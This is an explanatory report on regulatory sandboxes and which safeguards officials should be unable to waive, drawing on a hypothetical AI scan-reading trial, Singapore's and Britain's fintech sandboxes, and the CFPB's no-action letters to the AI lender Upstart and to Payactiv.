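# Which Safeguards Should Be Non-Waivable in AI Regulatory Sandboxes

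## How sandboxes, waivers and exemptions work

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited scheme in which firms test a product while a regulator advises them, relaxes rules, or both. Suppose a British hospital wants to use a sandbox to test an AI system that reads X-rays and CT scans and writes the reports without a doctor checking each one. This would currently break the law. According to the NHS's guide for software developers, *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, only qualified and trained human operators can be responsible for the clinical evaluation of a scan, and AI may support their decisions but not replace them.

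The hospital has a reason to ask. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that 56% of radiology departments see no effect on their workload from AI and 37% see an increase, perhaps partly because a person still has to check the results. There are also reasons to hesitate. In polling for the College, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology in some capacity, but only with sufficient clinical oversight, and the College's members have limited trust in the tools' accuracy. *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a consultation by DSIT, the British technology ministry, includes a trial of autonomous scan reading among its ideas. Ministers expect to have new sandbox powers ready in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026).

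Somebody would then have to decide which rules to suspend. The trial cannot happen unless the rule that a human evaluates each scan is suspended, but it can happen without suspending a patient's right to compensation for a missed tumour. It is less obvious whether patients must know that no doctor looked at their scan, and who counts the mistakes. A flexible requirement is a rule that an official may relax or replace during a test. A non-waivable safeguard, or fixed requirement, is a protection that the official running the sandbox has no power to suspend.

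Regulators were making such choices before the practice had a name. In 2004 the central bank of the Philippines let two telecommunications companies pilot mobile money under relaxed rules and close oversight, and it issued general guidelines on electronic money five years later. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, gave the sandbox its distinct identity in 2016, according to CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a count of more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or other technology by 2025, 31 of them national schemes focused on AI. On 4 December 2026 the EU's member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are not binding. Divissenko's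 *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) describes the proposal behind them as a non-binding recommendation, though one that could simplify regulation from the bottom up.

### Forms of relief

Regulators can help the hospital in at least five ways, and each leaves its patients in a different position.

The mildest is advice, where officials explain to the hospital and the system's maker what the law already allows. The software may flag abnormalities or draft a preliminary report, provided a qualified person takes responsibility for the final one. Every rule stays in force. DSIT says that most British sandboxes are advisory, but the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reserves the term "regulatory sandbox" for schemes that modify or suspend legal requirements. The UK government's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* uses the term more loosely, to describe an AI medical device scheme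 whose pilot, from May 2024 to March 2025, set out to explore regulatory difficulties and inform later guidance and rule changes.

Advice can still alter a product. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, when the French data protection authority worked with the employment agency France Travail on a generative AI tool for jobseekers, it recommended filters for sensitive terms and standard prompts telling users to enter as little personal data as possible. But how far firms can rely on advice varies. On its *Regulatory Sandbox* page, the FCA warns that firms follow its "informal steers" at their own risk, since it may change its mind.

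Relief from prior approval goes further. Prior approval is a licence, authorisation or certificate that a firm normally needs before its product reaches the public. If the scan reader needs one, the regulator might issue a limited licence, valid at one hospital for six months, with proportionately lighter entry requirements. Alternatively, the law might contain an exemption, a provision that takes a class of activity outside a rule, usually on conditions. An exemption for hospital trials of scan-reading software would let them run without a licence.

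Exempting a firm from licensing can remove far more protection than giving it a limited licence, because other protections often depend on the licence. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the plan for the British scheme, considered exempting test firms from authorisation altogether. It noted that the regulator's usual powers would not apply to these firms, and that their customers would generally lose access to the financial ombudsman and the compensation scheme. The FCA dropped the idea, although the reason it gave was that EU law left too little room for it.

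A waiver is a decision that a named party does not have to follow a named rule for a set time. Suppose Parliament gave the Care Quality Commission, which enforces the radiation rules in England, the power to waive them. The Commission could tell this hospital that its chest X-rays do not have to be evaluated by a human for six months. It would probably demand a compensating measure, which is something the hospital does in place of following the waived rule, such as having a radiologist reread one scan in twenty. The rest of the law would still apply, including the rule that a trained professional must justify each exposure to radiation.

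A waiver makes lawful what would otherwise be a breach, so a patient whose claim depends on that breach may lose the claim. The FCA warned in 2015 that waivers might hamper civil claims for breach of statutory duty and might affect how the ombudsman judged a complaint. The compensation scheme would pay only if the firm had also broken the general law, for instance through negligence. An official who waives a rule about who reads scans can therefore reduce patients' remedies without changing any rule about remedies. A waiver also covers only rules that the body granting it has authority to waive. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a company with a waiver from Utah is still exposed to liability under Californian or federal law.

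A no-action letter would give the hospital weaker protection. In such a letter, a regulator states that it does not intend to enforce a given rule against a firm, but the rule still applies. The hospital would be breaking the radiation rules every day of the trial, and only one regulator would have promised not to act. The FCA says that its own letters last only as long as the test, cover only its own disciplinary action and do not limit what a firm owes consumers. In its 2015 plan, however, it warned that these letters, like waivers, might hamper claims for breach of statutory duty.

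People often confuse immunity from fines with immunity from lawsuits. A patient with a missed fracture can still sue if the law protects the hospital only from fines, but bears the loss if the law protects it from lawsuits. Protection from fines can also be partial. Besides exempting a firm from state law outright, Utah can cap its civil penalties or give it a "cure period", which is time to fix a breach.

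Relief can even take effect without a decision by the regulator. Under a deemed approval rule, a regulator's silence after a deadline counts as consent. A hospital that applied in March and had heard nothing by the June deadline could switch the system on, even if nobody had read the application.

### Kinds of safeguard

The hospital might ask for relief from any of the protections below. The details of the trial are invented.

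| Safeguard | In the scan-reading trial |
|---|---|
| Prior approval | The device regulator examines the system before any hospital uses it |
| Risk analysis | The maker works out how the system could fail, for example on images from an unfamiliar scanner, and what to do about it |
| Consent and disclosure | Staff tell patients that no clinician will read the scan, and patients may refuse |
| Limits on scale | One hospital, chest X-rays only, 2,000 patients, six months |
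| Monitoring and incident reporting | A radiologist rereads a sample, and the hospital reports each serious miss to the regulator |
| Power to stop | The regulator can halt the trial at any time |
| Redress | An injured patient can get compensation or correction through the courts, an ombudsman, insurance or the firm |
| Bans | The hospital may not give one ethnic group a worse service, in a trial or outside it |

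These protections matter most in real-world testing, which means testing an AI system outside the laboratory on real people or decisions. A mistake hurts nobody when the hospital runs the system on last year's X-rays, which it has already diagnosed, but could send one of this morning's patients home with an untreated cancer.

Several of the safeguards are of little use alone. A regulator will not know to stop a dangerous trial unless somebody reports the system's errors. A patient cannot claim compensation for a misread scan without finding out that the system misread it. Limits on scale, unusually, help even against failures that nobody foresaw, because they cap the number of people any failure can reach.

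In 2015, the FCA thought that relying on informed consent would suit only sophisticated customers, because others might not understand that their rights were limited. It also expected cautious customers to opt out, which would distort the results. A patient in an emergency department with chest pain would also struggle to weigh the terms of a software trial.

A trial also needs an exit plan, which covers what happens to users, data and obligations when the test ends or someone stops it. If the regulator halts the scan trial because of missed tumours, somebody has to reread the scans the system has already reported and call patients back. The EU's new principles call for procedures to suspend or end harmful experiments, but the "exit strategy" they mention is, as The Brussels Times describes it, a plan for putting the firm's product on the market, so patients still need a plan of their own.

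### Means and outcomes

Rules can prescribe a means or an outcome, and the radiation regulations have elements of both. The requirement that a qualified human evaluate the scan prescribes a means, because it determines who does the work regardless of how well they do it. The regulations also cover software that directly assists the evaluation. Healthcare Inspectorate Wales (2026) explains that there must be acceptable performance criteria for this software and measures to improve inadequate equipment. This is closer to an outcome rule, since any design that performs well enough is acceptable, though much depends on who sets the criteria.

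The distinction matters for waivers because a test can often replace a prescribed means and still achieve the required outcome. The hospital could drop the human reader and promise instead that the system will miss no more fractures than its radiologists missed last year. Similarly, the statute governing the FCA's waivers lets the regulator waive a rule only if compliance would be unduly burdensome or "would not achieve the purpose for which the rules were made", and only if the waiver would not set back the regulator's own objectives. A regulator can ask whether the purpose of a rule requiring a human reader could be met without one. That question makes little sense for a rule that simply forbids unsafe diagnosis, because the rule and its purpose are the same.

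Replacing a required means with a required outcome is riskier than it sounds, because a rule about means may serve several purposes. DSIT notes that an AI model cannot be an "operator" under the radiation rules because it is not an individual and cannot hold professional registration or legal accountability. A human reader provides accuracy and is also answerable for mistakes. An accuracy target replaces only the accuracy, so the hospital would have to name a responsible person separately.

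An outcome rule also protects people only if someone can measure the outcome. If a certain cancer shows up in one chest X-ray in a thousand, a trial with 2,000 patients will contain about two cases, which is too few to tell whether the system misses a tenth of such cancers or half of them. The sandbox limits the trial's size to keep patients safe, so the hospital would first need to test the system on a large archive of old scans.

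### Power, not importance

"Non-waivable" describes what an official may do, not how important a rule is. The FCA can waive or modify its own rules but not national or international law, so its power to waive a rule depends on who made it. A customer might well care more about one of the regulator's own rules than about a minor provision in a statute. The requirement for a human reader is about as important as any rule in radiology, yet the purpose of the hospital's trial is to suspend it.

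A safeguard is waivable if the statute allows officials to waive it, even if the current official never would. The head of a sandbox may be determined never to waive patients' right to compensation, but the next head may think differently or be persuaded by an applicant.

There is a reasonable case for letting officials choose the safeguards, because the right protection depends on the test and no legislature can foresee every test. For that reason, the FCA preferred in 2015 to agree safeguards with each firm case by case. But the firm takes part in those discussions, usually without the people it will test the product on.

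A sandbox that keeps every existing rule can test only what the law already allows, while one that waives them all experiments on people without protection, so every sandbox has to settle somewhere in between. Compensating measures can also limit what a trial is able to test without anyone noticing. In its 2015 plan, the FCA described a possible test of automated financial advice in which human advisers would review each recommendation before any transaction went through. That is a good way to compare an algorithm with a person, but the same precaution would defeat the purpose of the hospital's trial, which is to find out what happens when nobody reviews each report.

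Few AI sandboxes have run long enough to show which safeguards should be non-waivable, so much of the evidence comes from older fields. The eight cases below cover finance, spaceflight, road traffic and medicine as well as AI. Each is included because somebody had to decide which protections a test could do without, and left a record of the decision. The last case consists of proposals, which have no results yet and are useful mainly for showing how wide a waiver power can be. The cases are not a random sample, because investigators write long reports about accidents while uneventful tests leave few records. The cases can therefore show how the loss of a safeguard led to harm, but not how often that happens.

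## Singapore and Britain: financial sandboxes with written limits

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is both the central bank and the financial regulator, published its *FinTech Regulatory Sandbox Guidelines* in 2016. An annex names four requirements that MAS intends to maintain during a test and fourteen that it may relax. Brunei Darussalam Central Bank borrowed the format in December 2020, when it added a similar pair of lists to its *Guidelines on FinTech Regulatory Sandbox* (2017). The Brunei guidelines, last amended in May 2026, still contain both lists.

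| Requirement | Singapore (2016) | Brunei (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality of customer information | Maintain | Maintain |
| Honesty and integrity, under the "fit and proper" criteria | Maintain | Maintain |
| Handling of customers' money and assets | Maintain | Maintain |
| Prevention of money laundering and terrorist financing | Maintain | Maintain |
| Reputation | May relax | Maintain |
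| Financial soundness | May relax | Maintain |
| Fund solvency and capital adequacy | May relax | May relax |
| Credit rating | May relax | May relax |
| Board composition | May relax | May relax |
| Management experience | May relax | May relax |
| Relative size | May relax | May relax |
| Licence fees | May relax | May relax |
| Asset maintenance, cash balances, minimum liquid assets, minimum paid-up capital (four separate items in Singapore) | May relax | May relax, apparently as "financial requirements" |
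| Track record | May relax | Not listed |
| The regulator's guidelines, such as those on technology risk and outsourcing | May relax | Not listed |

### The principle behind Singapore's lists

MAS does not explain why it can relax some requirements and not others, but most of those it can relax concern a firm's size, wealth or experience. A start-up fails these because it is new, but it can test its product while still protecting customers' data and following the rules against money laundering. MAS makes the same distinction for a firm's managers, who may lack experience but must be honest.

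Limits on scale also work better against some failures than others. A cap on the number of customers contains the damage if a firm with little capital collapses, but it does not protect people outside the test from the harms of money laundering.

The fixed rule that firms keep customers' money separate from their own makes up for some of the relaxed rules. If a poorly funded payments firm goes bankrupt, its customers can still recover money kept this way. This does not work for insurance, because policyholders depend on the insurer having enough money to pay claims. Relaxing solvency rules therefore removes much of what they paid for.

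Both lists are only examples. MAS decides what to relax for each applicant, and nothing in the annex stops it from relaxing one of the four "maintain" items. Those items therefore state what MAS intends to keep, but they are not strictly non-waivable. The guidelines set a firmer limit by offering relief only from requirements that MAS itself prescribes.

The lists can also change under pressure. According to Freshfields' *MAS finalised regulatory sandbox guidelines*, MAS added its outsourcing guidelines to the list of relaxable requirements because respondents to its consultation asked it to. MAS's *Sandbox Express Guidelines* (2020) later added a faster route for tests in pre-defined environments, and MAS widened eligibility from January 2022. The original relaxable list seems to have remained in place through these changes, since Chambers' *Fintech 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, presents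 it as current.

### The odd place of technology risk

There are some good reasons for a financial technology sandbox to relax guidance on managing technology risk, strange as that is. MAS's guidelines describe good practice and are not binding law, so relaxing them gives up less than relaxing a statute would. A start-up with ten employees may also be unable to follow advice that suits a bank. Applicants must still test the product in a laboratory first, tell MAS what risks they found and propose ways to reduce them, so some risk analysis remains.

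Still, the relaxation fits badly with the first item on the fixed list. A firm must keep customer information confidential, but MAS may excuse it from the guidance on running secure systems. The firm can then choose how to protect the information, but if its security is weak, it may not discover a leak for months. A shorter set of controls for small firms would probably have been better than an exemption. Brunei's list leaves technology risk out, but this is inconclusive because its lists, like MAS's, are only examples.

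Several protections appear in the main text of MAS's guidelines instead of the annex. A firm must tell customers that the service is in a sandbox, disclose the main risks and get customers to acknowledge that they understand them. It has to propose limits, such as an end date, a maximum number of customers or a ceiling on transactions, and estimate the largest loss the test could cause. It also needs a complaints channel and an exit plan, and must meet its existing obligations to customers before it leaves the sandbox.

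The guidelines are weaker on stopping a dangerous test. A test ends if a flaw makes its risks greater than its benefits and the firm "acknowledges that the flaw cannot be resolved" in time. MAS can end tests for other reasons, such as a breach of conditions, so a firm that refused to acknowledge a flaw probably couldn't keep testing for long. Brunei's guidelines copy the acknowledgement clause but also let the central bank stop a test for any other reason it determines.

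### Britain's restricted licences

The FCA chose which tools to use for each firm. It could grant a restricted authorisation, give individual guidance on how a rule applied, waive one of its own rules or issue a no-action letter. No-action letters are better known from the United States, where a consumer regulator gave one to an AI lender. By April 2019, 41 firms had obtained a restricted authorisation, or a change to an existing authorisation, in order to test, according to the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019).

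For a restricted authorisation, the FCA assesses the application in proportion to the planned test and agrees legally binding restrictions with the firm, for example on the number or type of customers. The firm must still meet the Threshold Conditions, the statutory minimum for every authorised firm, which include adequate resources and suitability. The FCA cannot waive these conditions because they are in an Act of Parliament, so Britain had firmer limits than Singapore even without a list like MAS's. The adequate resources condition overlaps with several items on MAS's relaxable list but is fixed in Britain, although a firm with fifty customers may need less money to meet it than one with a million.

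These limits made it hard for some firms to take part. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA outlines lessons learned in year one of its regulatory sandbox* (2017) reports that firms, particularly smaller start-ups, had difficulty getting authorised as insurers or multilateral trading facilities (a type of trading venue). This hinders innovation, but an insurer that cannot pay claims should not be tested on real policyholders.

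Other obstacles lay outside the FCA's power. For example, a waiver from the regulator did not oblige a bank to open an account for a sandbox firm. The legal news service Out-Law quotes the FCA's complaint that banks were denying services to these firms and seemed to be refusing all applicants of certain kinds.

The FCA negotiated many of the customer safeguards test by test, as it had planned. In 2015 it had considered, as an alternative, a general rule that firms must compensate customers for any loss, including investment losses, and prove beforehand that they could afford to. The FCA did make exit plans compulsory, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), so that a firm could close a test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. Firms that used digital currencies to send money abroad also had to guarantee the sums and refund any money lost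 in transit.

CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation* reports that human advisers often checked the output in tests of automated financial advice, as the FCA had envisaged. One firm automated the whole process and sent its reports straight to customers, but told them not to act until they received a second notice. Laka, a bicycle insurer, charged members each month according to the group's actual claims, which could have led to alarming bills. It capped the premium so that customers knew the most they could owe.

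No general list of safeguards would have included Laka's cap. But safeguards like it depend on an official noticing the risk before the test starts, so the next firm's customers are not guaranteed the same protection.

### Evidence on funding and survival

In the sandbox's first year, the FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test, according to Finextra's *FCA issues sandbox progress report*. Central Banking's *UK's FCA claims success after first year of 'sandbox'* reports that 75% of participants completed their tests and 90% of these continued towards a wider launch. These figures are weak evidence of the sandbox's effect, because the FCA had picked about one applicant in three. The FCA's *Financial Conduct Authority outlines lessons learned* acknowledged at the time that it was too early to judge the overall impact.

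According to the 2019 evaluation, 76% of the firms that tested in the first cohort were still active in Britain about two years later, against 57% of the firms whose applications the FCA had turned down. Rejected applicants are a better comparison group than start-ups in general, since they also wanted to enter the sandbox. But whatever led the FCA to reject them, such as poor preparation, could also have led them to fail. The FCA accepts that it cannot know how the tested firms would have done without its support.

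The strongest evidence comes from *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared as a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves the world's central banks. Because firms entered the British sandbox at different times, the study compares the change in a firm's funding after entry with the change over the same period at firms outside. This keeps a general boom in fintech from being mistaken for an effect of the sandbox. The data run from early 2014 to mid-2019.

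Firms that entered raised 15% more capital afterwards, and their probability of raising any rose by 50% in relative terms, which would take a firm with a 10% chance in a given period to 15%. Entry also improved survival and increased patenting.

The method accounts less well for when firms apply. They tend to apply when they have a product ready for customers, which is also when they look for investors, so the 15% estimate may be somewhat too high. It is still the most credible one of the effect on funding.

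VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* points out that investors know less than founders do about a new product, especially when its regulatory position is unclear. Acceptance by the FCA may reassure them. If that is the main reason funding rose, a sandbox could provide much of the benefit through screening and advice, without waiving any rules.

### Where "40% faster" and "6.6 times" come from

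Governments often prefer to cite two more striking figures, that sandboxes get products to market 40% faster and that they bring firms 6.6 times more investment. DSIT cites both in its AI Growth Lab proposal and credits them to the OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which took them from other publications.

The 40% figure matches a result in the FCA's 2019 evaluation. On average, the FCA decided sandbox applications from both general insurance intermediaries, such as brokers, and payments firms in about 60% of the standard time. It warned that the samples were small, that many sandbox firms were not comparable with ordinary applicants, and that the count left out the weeks of help firms received before applying. The figure therefore measures how long the FCA took to decide certain applications, not how long firms took to reach the market.

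The OECD's paper, citing an academic article, describes the 40% as an increase in "average speed to market" and says the sandbox had supported more than 700 firms. The FCA's own count of nearly 700 firms covered its whole innovation programme. Only 110 firms had tested in the sandbox, were testing in it or were preparing to test.

The evaluation also covers a separate FCA service that helps new asset managers prepare their applications. The FCA decided those applications in 102 days, compared with 199 for firms that applied directly. It attributes the difference to the effort its staff and the firms put in, so a regulator can evidently make faster decisions without relaxing the rules.

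The 6.6 figure has a weaker basis. The OECD cites Goo and Heo (2020), *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry*, but they did not calculate it. They mention as background that companies increased their average investment 6.6 times after graduating from the British sandbox, and do not explain how this was measured. There is also no comparison group, and start-ups that survive usually raise more money in each round. A firm that raised £200,000 for a prototype and later £1.3 million for a launch would show a 6.5-fold increase even if it had never entered a sandbox.

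In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra made a stronger version of the claim, telling the House of Lords for the government that firms in an FCA sandbox had received 6.6 times more investment "compared to non-participants" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Her answer cites Goo and Heo, who made no such comparison. Cornelli and colleagues did compare participants with other firms, and the 15% increase they found amounts to 1.15 times as much investment.

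Goo and Heo compared nine countries that had adopted sandboxes with nine that had not. In the adopting countries, total venture investment in fintech rose by an average of 37.7% and the average investment by 86.4%, and both grew more than in the other group. Nine countries is a small sample, though, and governments may have set up sandboxes because their fintech industries were already growing quickly. The number of deals did not rise, and the before-and-after test suggests that it fell. Investors seem to have put more money into fewer deals, which is an odd result for a policy meant to help newcomers.

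### What the public learns

Most of this research measures money, speed or survival, and very little examines whether customers were better off. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) observe that the motivation for the British sandbox was vague from the outset. Policymakers emphasised benefits to the public, while entrepreneurs and investors talked about it as a way to get funding and grow.

Funding is a poor measure of consumer outcomes because investors will pay more for a firm if a sandbox helps it launch a good product, but also if relaxed rules let it leave its losses with customers. The funding studies do not compare customers' losses in tests with and without capital requirements, which would be necessary to find out whether these requirements can safely be flexible.

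Outsiders cannot easily do it either, because regulators routinely publish so little about individual tests. MAS commits to publishing information such as the firm's name and the test's start and end dates. The FCA's *Innovation Hub* page charts the technologies that firms use and lists their business models. Brunei's central bank requires firms to send it a final report within 30 days, with a full account of incidents and complaints and the lessons of any failed test, but its guidelines do not require anyone to publish the report. A firm planning a similar product may therefore never learn what went wrong in an earlier test.

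Defenders of sandboxes reply that the knowledge reaches the public in other ways. For example, the OECD's paper says a project in the FCA's fifth cohort led to changes in anti-money-laundering rules to let financial institutions use customers' electronic identities. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, argues in The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation* that live tests help firms identify safeguards they can build into their products. The FCA also publishes general findings, and in 2019 it promised to collect more information from the firms it supports. It rightly notes that some benefits take years to appear and that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

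Firms value the service. Applications to the sandbox rose from 52 in 2024/25 to 142 in 2025/26, according to the FCA's *Theme 4*, but this increase doesn't show how the sandbox affects the firms' customers.

One early test measured what happened to customers. In the first cohort, HSBC and the start-up Pariti tested an app with automated rules to help people save, and the FCA's behavioural economists worked with them beforehand to make sure the results would be statistically significant. Customers who used the rules saved around 20% more than similar people outside the trial. Regulators could ask for a comparison like this whenever a test is large enough to support one, and publish the result even when the product fails.

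## United States: an AI lender shielded from fair-lending enforcement

Upstart is a California company whose software decides who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. Its partner banks lend the money and set their own criteria, but all use the same machine-learning model to predict whether an applicant will default or repay early. Upstart (2020) told its regulator that the model by then used more than 800 variables, including education and work history.

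A lender using such a model can break the law without intending to. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. Regulators long read the Act as also covering disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group and the lender either has no legitimate business need for it or could meet that need in a less discriminatory way. Considering which university applicants attended might have this effect even if the lender never asks about race.

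The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator that enforces the Act, issued its first no-action letter to Upstart in September 2017 and gave the company a second in November 2020. Upstart said it needed the letters because regulators expected lenders to test AI models for disparate impact but would not say which results were acceptable.

### What the letters covered

According to the CFPB, the first letter said only that staff had "no present intent" to recommend action against Upstart under the Act. The second letter, which had a 36-month term, went further. Consumer Finance Monitor (2020) reports that the CFPB itself promised not to make supervisory findings or bring enforcement actions against Upstart for discriminating against applicants or discouraging them. It made the same promise about its powers over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

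This relief went beyond the problem Upstart had described. The company was unsure how to test for unintended disparities, but the promise covered discrimination on any prohibited basis, apparently including intentional discrimination.

The letters bound only the CFPB. Rejected applicants could still sue, and states could still enforce the law. The CFPB's *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) says that even its sandbox approvals, a stronger form of relief, "never could bind" state or private plaintiffs.

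In return, Upstart sent the CFPB quarterly data comparing its model with a conventional one. For the second letter, it also agreed to a testing plan. According to FindKnowDo's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter to Lending Platform's AI-Driven Underwriting Model*, the plan required periodic tests for adverse impact and for accuracy by group, research into less discriminatory models, and comparisons of access to credit. Upstart also had to notify the CFPB before making significant changes to the model. The relief covered a business far larger than a typical test. In 2021, Upstart's bank partners made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion.

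### More loans, but the same gap?

In 2019 the CFPB published Upstart's early results in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*, which compares Upstart's model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional data and no machine learning.

| Applicants | Approvals compared with the traditional model |
|---|---|
| All | 27% more |
| Each tested race, ethnicity and sex group | 23–29% more |
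| Credit scores of 620 to 660 | About twice as many |
| Under 25 | 32% more |
| Incomes under $50,000 | 13% more |

Interest rates on approved loans were also 16% lower on average. Upstart later reported that in 2019 its model approved 44% more people than a traditional one. These benefits are large if real, but Upstart ran the simulations itself and the CFPB did not replicate them. A bank's actual model might also have performed better than the hypothetical one used for comparison.

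The results for minority, female and older applicants showed no disparities that needed further analysis under the plan. But this test, too, compared Upstart's model with the traditional one. Suppose a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, and a new model approves 50% and 37.5%. Both approval rates rise by a quarter, but a Black applicant is still three-quarters as likely as a white applicant to be approved. A test of whether the new model is worse than the old one will not flag a gap present in both.

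In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a more direct comparison, which concluded that Upstart charged graduates of some minority-serving universities more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. On 1 December, the day after the second no-action letter was dated, the company agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model.

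Upstart had already stopped grouping universities by their students' entrance test scores. It grouped them by graduates' average income instead, and adjusted the figures so that minority-serving institutions equaled other universities on average.

Relman Colfax measured gaps in approvals with the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate for a protected group divided by the rate for a comparison group. In the example above, the ratio is 0.75 under both models. The firm investigated further if the ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of the firm's four reports, found that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in data from early 2021, late 2021 and early 2022. Women also had lower approval rates than their comparison group, as did Hispanic applicants in the latest data,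 but the ratios for both groups stayed above 0.90. Differences in price were too small to count under the firm's thresholds.

A low ratio does not prove a violation, because the calculation excludes creditworthiness by design. Relman Colfax often finds similar gaps in other lenders' models. Upstart told National Mortgage News that the disparity was "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", including in credit scores.

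Relman Colfax also looked for proxies, which are variables that predict repayment solely or largely because they stand in for a characteristic such as race. It found no evidence of proxies, but it could not rule them out because its method could not examine the combinations of variables that a machine-learning model creates internally.

### How to find a less discriminatory model

Under the disparate impact test, a gap in approvals can be lawful if the model serves a legitimate business need and no alternative that discriminates less would also serve that need. Relman Colfax looked for such an alternative by varying the model's settings and combination of variables, then checking each version's accuracy and its effect on each group. The firm would not recommend a version that was meaningfully less accurate, or one that helped Black applicants but created a significant new disparity for another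 group, such as women.

The search found a version of the model that would probably have been viable and would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants. But Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so Relman Colfax could only recommend repeating the search on later versions.

Upstart and the monitor, Relman Colfax, then disagreed about what "meaningfully less accurate" means. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor's final report, explains both positions. In an invented example, the current model scores 80 for accuracy, though its true performance could be anywhere from 78 to 82, and an alternative scores 79. Relman Colfax would presume that the alternative is good enough because 79 is within that range. Upstart would measure the difference between the models directly. If the current model beats the alternative by 0.8 to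 1.2 points on the same borrowers, Upstart would consider it more accurate, however uncertain its own score may be.

Upstart is right that this is the better way to tell whether a difference exists. But with enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so the largest lenders would have the least reason to accept an alternative. The weakness of the monitor's approach is that the less precisely a lender can measure its model's performance, the worse an alternative it would have to accept.

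The importance of the lost accuracy depends on how much it would hurt Upstart's business. Upstart argued that it depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax's estimates of the effect on business were mixed, although the alternative model it found performed almost the same as the current one when predicting only defaults. Relman Colfax also knew of lenders that accept larger losses of accuracy in their own fairness testing.

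The disagreement matters a great deal in practice because developers optimise the current model for accuracy, so alternatives usually score at least slightly lower. Relman Colfax warned that if a fairer model has to match the current one exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one. Upstart did not accept the monitor's recommendation on this point, and the monitor had no power to overrule it. Upstart did accept nearly all the others, including a search for alternatives whenever a statistically significant ratio falls below 0.90.

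### The model outruns the regulator

On 13 April 2022, Upstart notified the CFPB that it planned to add many new variables to its model. The CFPB wanted time to evaluate them. On 27 May, according to JD Supra's *Fintech Legal Report* (2022), Upstart asked to cut the letter's term from 36 months to 18, so that it would expire three days later. The CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter and ended it on 8 June.

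Upstart said it needed to keep its risk models accurate while the economy was changing significantly. This is a fair point, since an outdated credit model can lead a lender to offer people loans they cannot repay. The company also noted that the CFPB was moving away from arrangements with individual firms, and it promised to keep testing every update before release.

The CFPB worried that people would take the letter as a finding that the model was lawful. Its no-action letters had shielded Upstart from enforcement for almost five years, but it said in the termination order, quoted by Consumer Finance Monitor, that it had never endorsed the model and had not done the analysis needed to tell whether it violated the Act. To continue the letter responsibly, the CFPB would have had to monitor the model more rigorously, which it and Upstart agreed would prevent quick decisions.

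Upstart kept lending after the letter ended. It lost its protection from CFPB enforcement but could change its model without the agency's review. A firm that can leave a sandbox and keep operating has little reason to wait for a slow reviewer.

Both sides should have expected this, because Upstart's 2020 application mentioned nine major versions of the model in six years, or about one every eight months, as well as many minor ones. At that rate, a 36-month letter would have to cover four or five major versions. The CFPB would either have to make Upstart wait while it reviewed each one in depth or shield a model it had never examined.

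The CFPB's 2025 policy dealt with this by automatically ending an approval when a firm materially changes its product, unless the firm has obtained an amendment. That stops an approval from covering a different product but doesn't speed up reviews. Another option is to approve a procedure instead of a model. The firm could release any version that passed agreed tests, but a new type of data, such as applicants' social media posts, would need a fresh review. Upstart already tested its updates before release, but there was no agreed pass mark, and the dispute with Relman Colfax suggests that one would have been hard to set.

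### Payactiv's safe harbour

Payactiv lost its special status three weeks after Upstart did. The company lets employees draw wages they have earned before payday and recovers the money from their next paycheck. In December 2020 the CFPB gave it a two-year sandbox approval. Orrick's *CFPB ends EWA sandbox* (2022) explains that the approval included a safe harbour from liability under the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit.

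A safe harbour from liability can defeat a customer's lawsuit as well as a regulator's penalty, so Payactiv's protection was potentially stronger than Upstart's. The CFPB later said that approvals never bound private plaintiffs, which is hard to reconcile with this. Perhaps the CFPB meant that a court could still decide whether the safe harbour applied.

On 3 June 2022 the CFPB warned Payactiv that it might end the approval, because the company had made public statements that wrongly suggested a CFPB endorsement. On 21 June Payactiv said it was planning to change its fees. The approval covered only the existing product, and the company wanted to make changes "without CFPB review", according to the order quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Earned Wage Access Firm Payactiv Loses CFPB Special Treatment* (2022). Payactiv therefore asked the CFPB to end the approval, and the CFPB agreed on 30 June.

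Fees are simple compared with an 800-variable model, so changing products are a problem outside AI too. A change in fees also bears directly on the rule the CFPB had relaxed, since that rule is meant to ensure that people know what borrowing costs.

### A policy that kept changing

The CFPB's first no-action policy, in 2016, covered products with a "substantial consumer benefit" and "substantial uncertainty" about how the law applied. New leaders made relief easier to get in 2018 and 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* attributes the policy shifts to the agency's broad discretion and changes in leadership.

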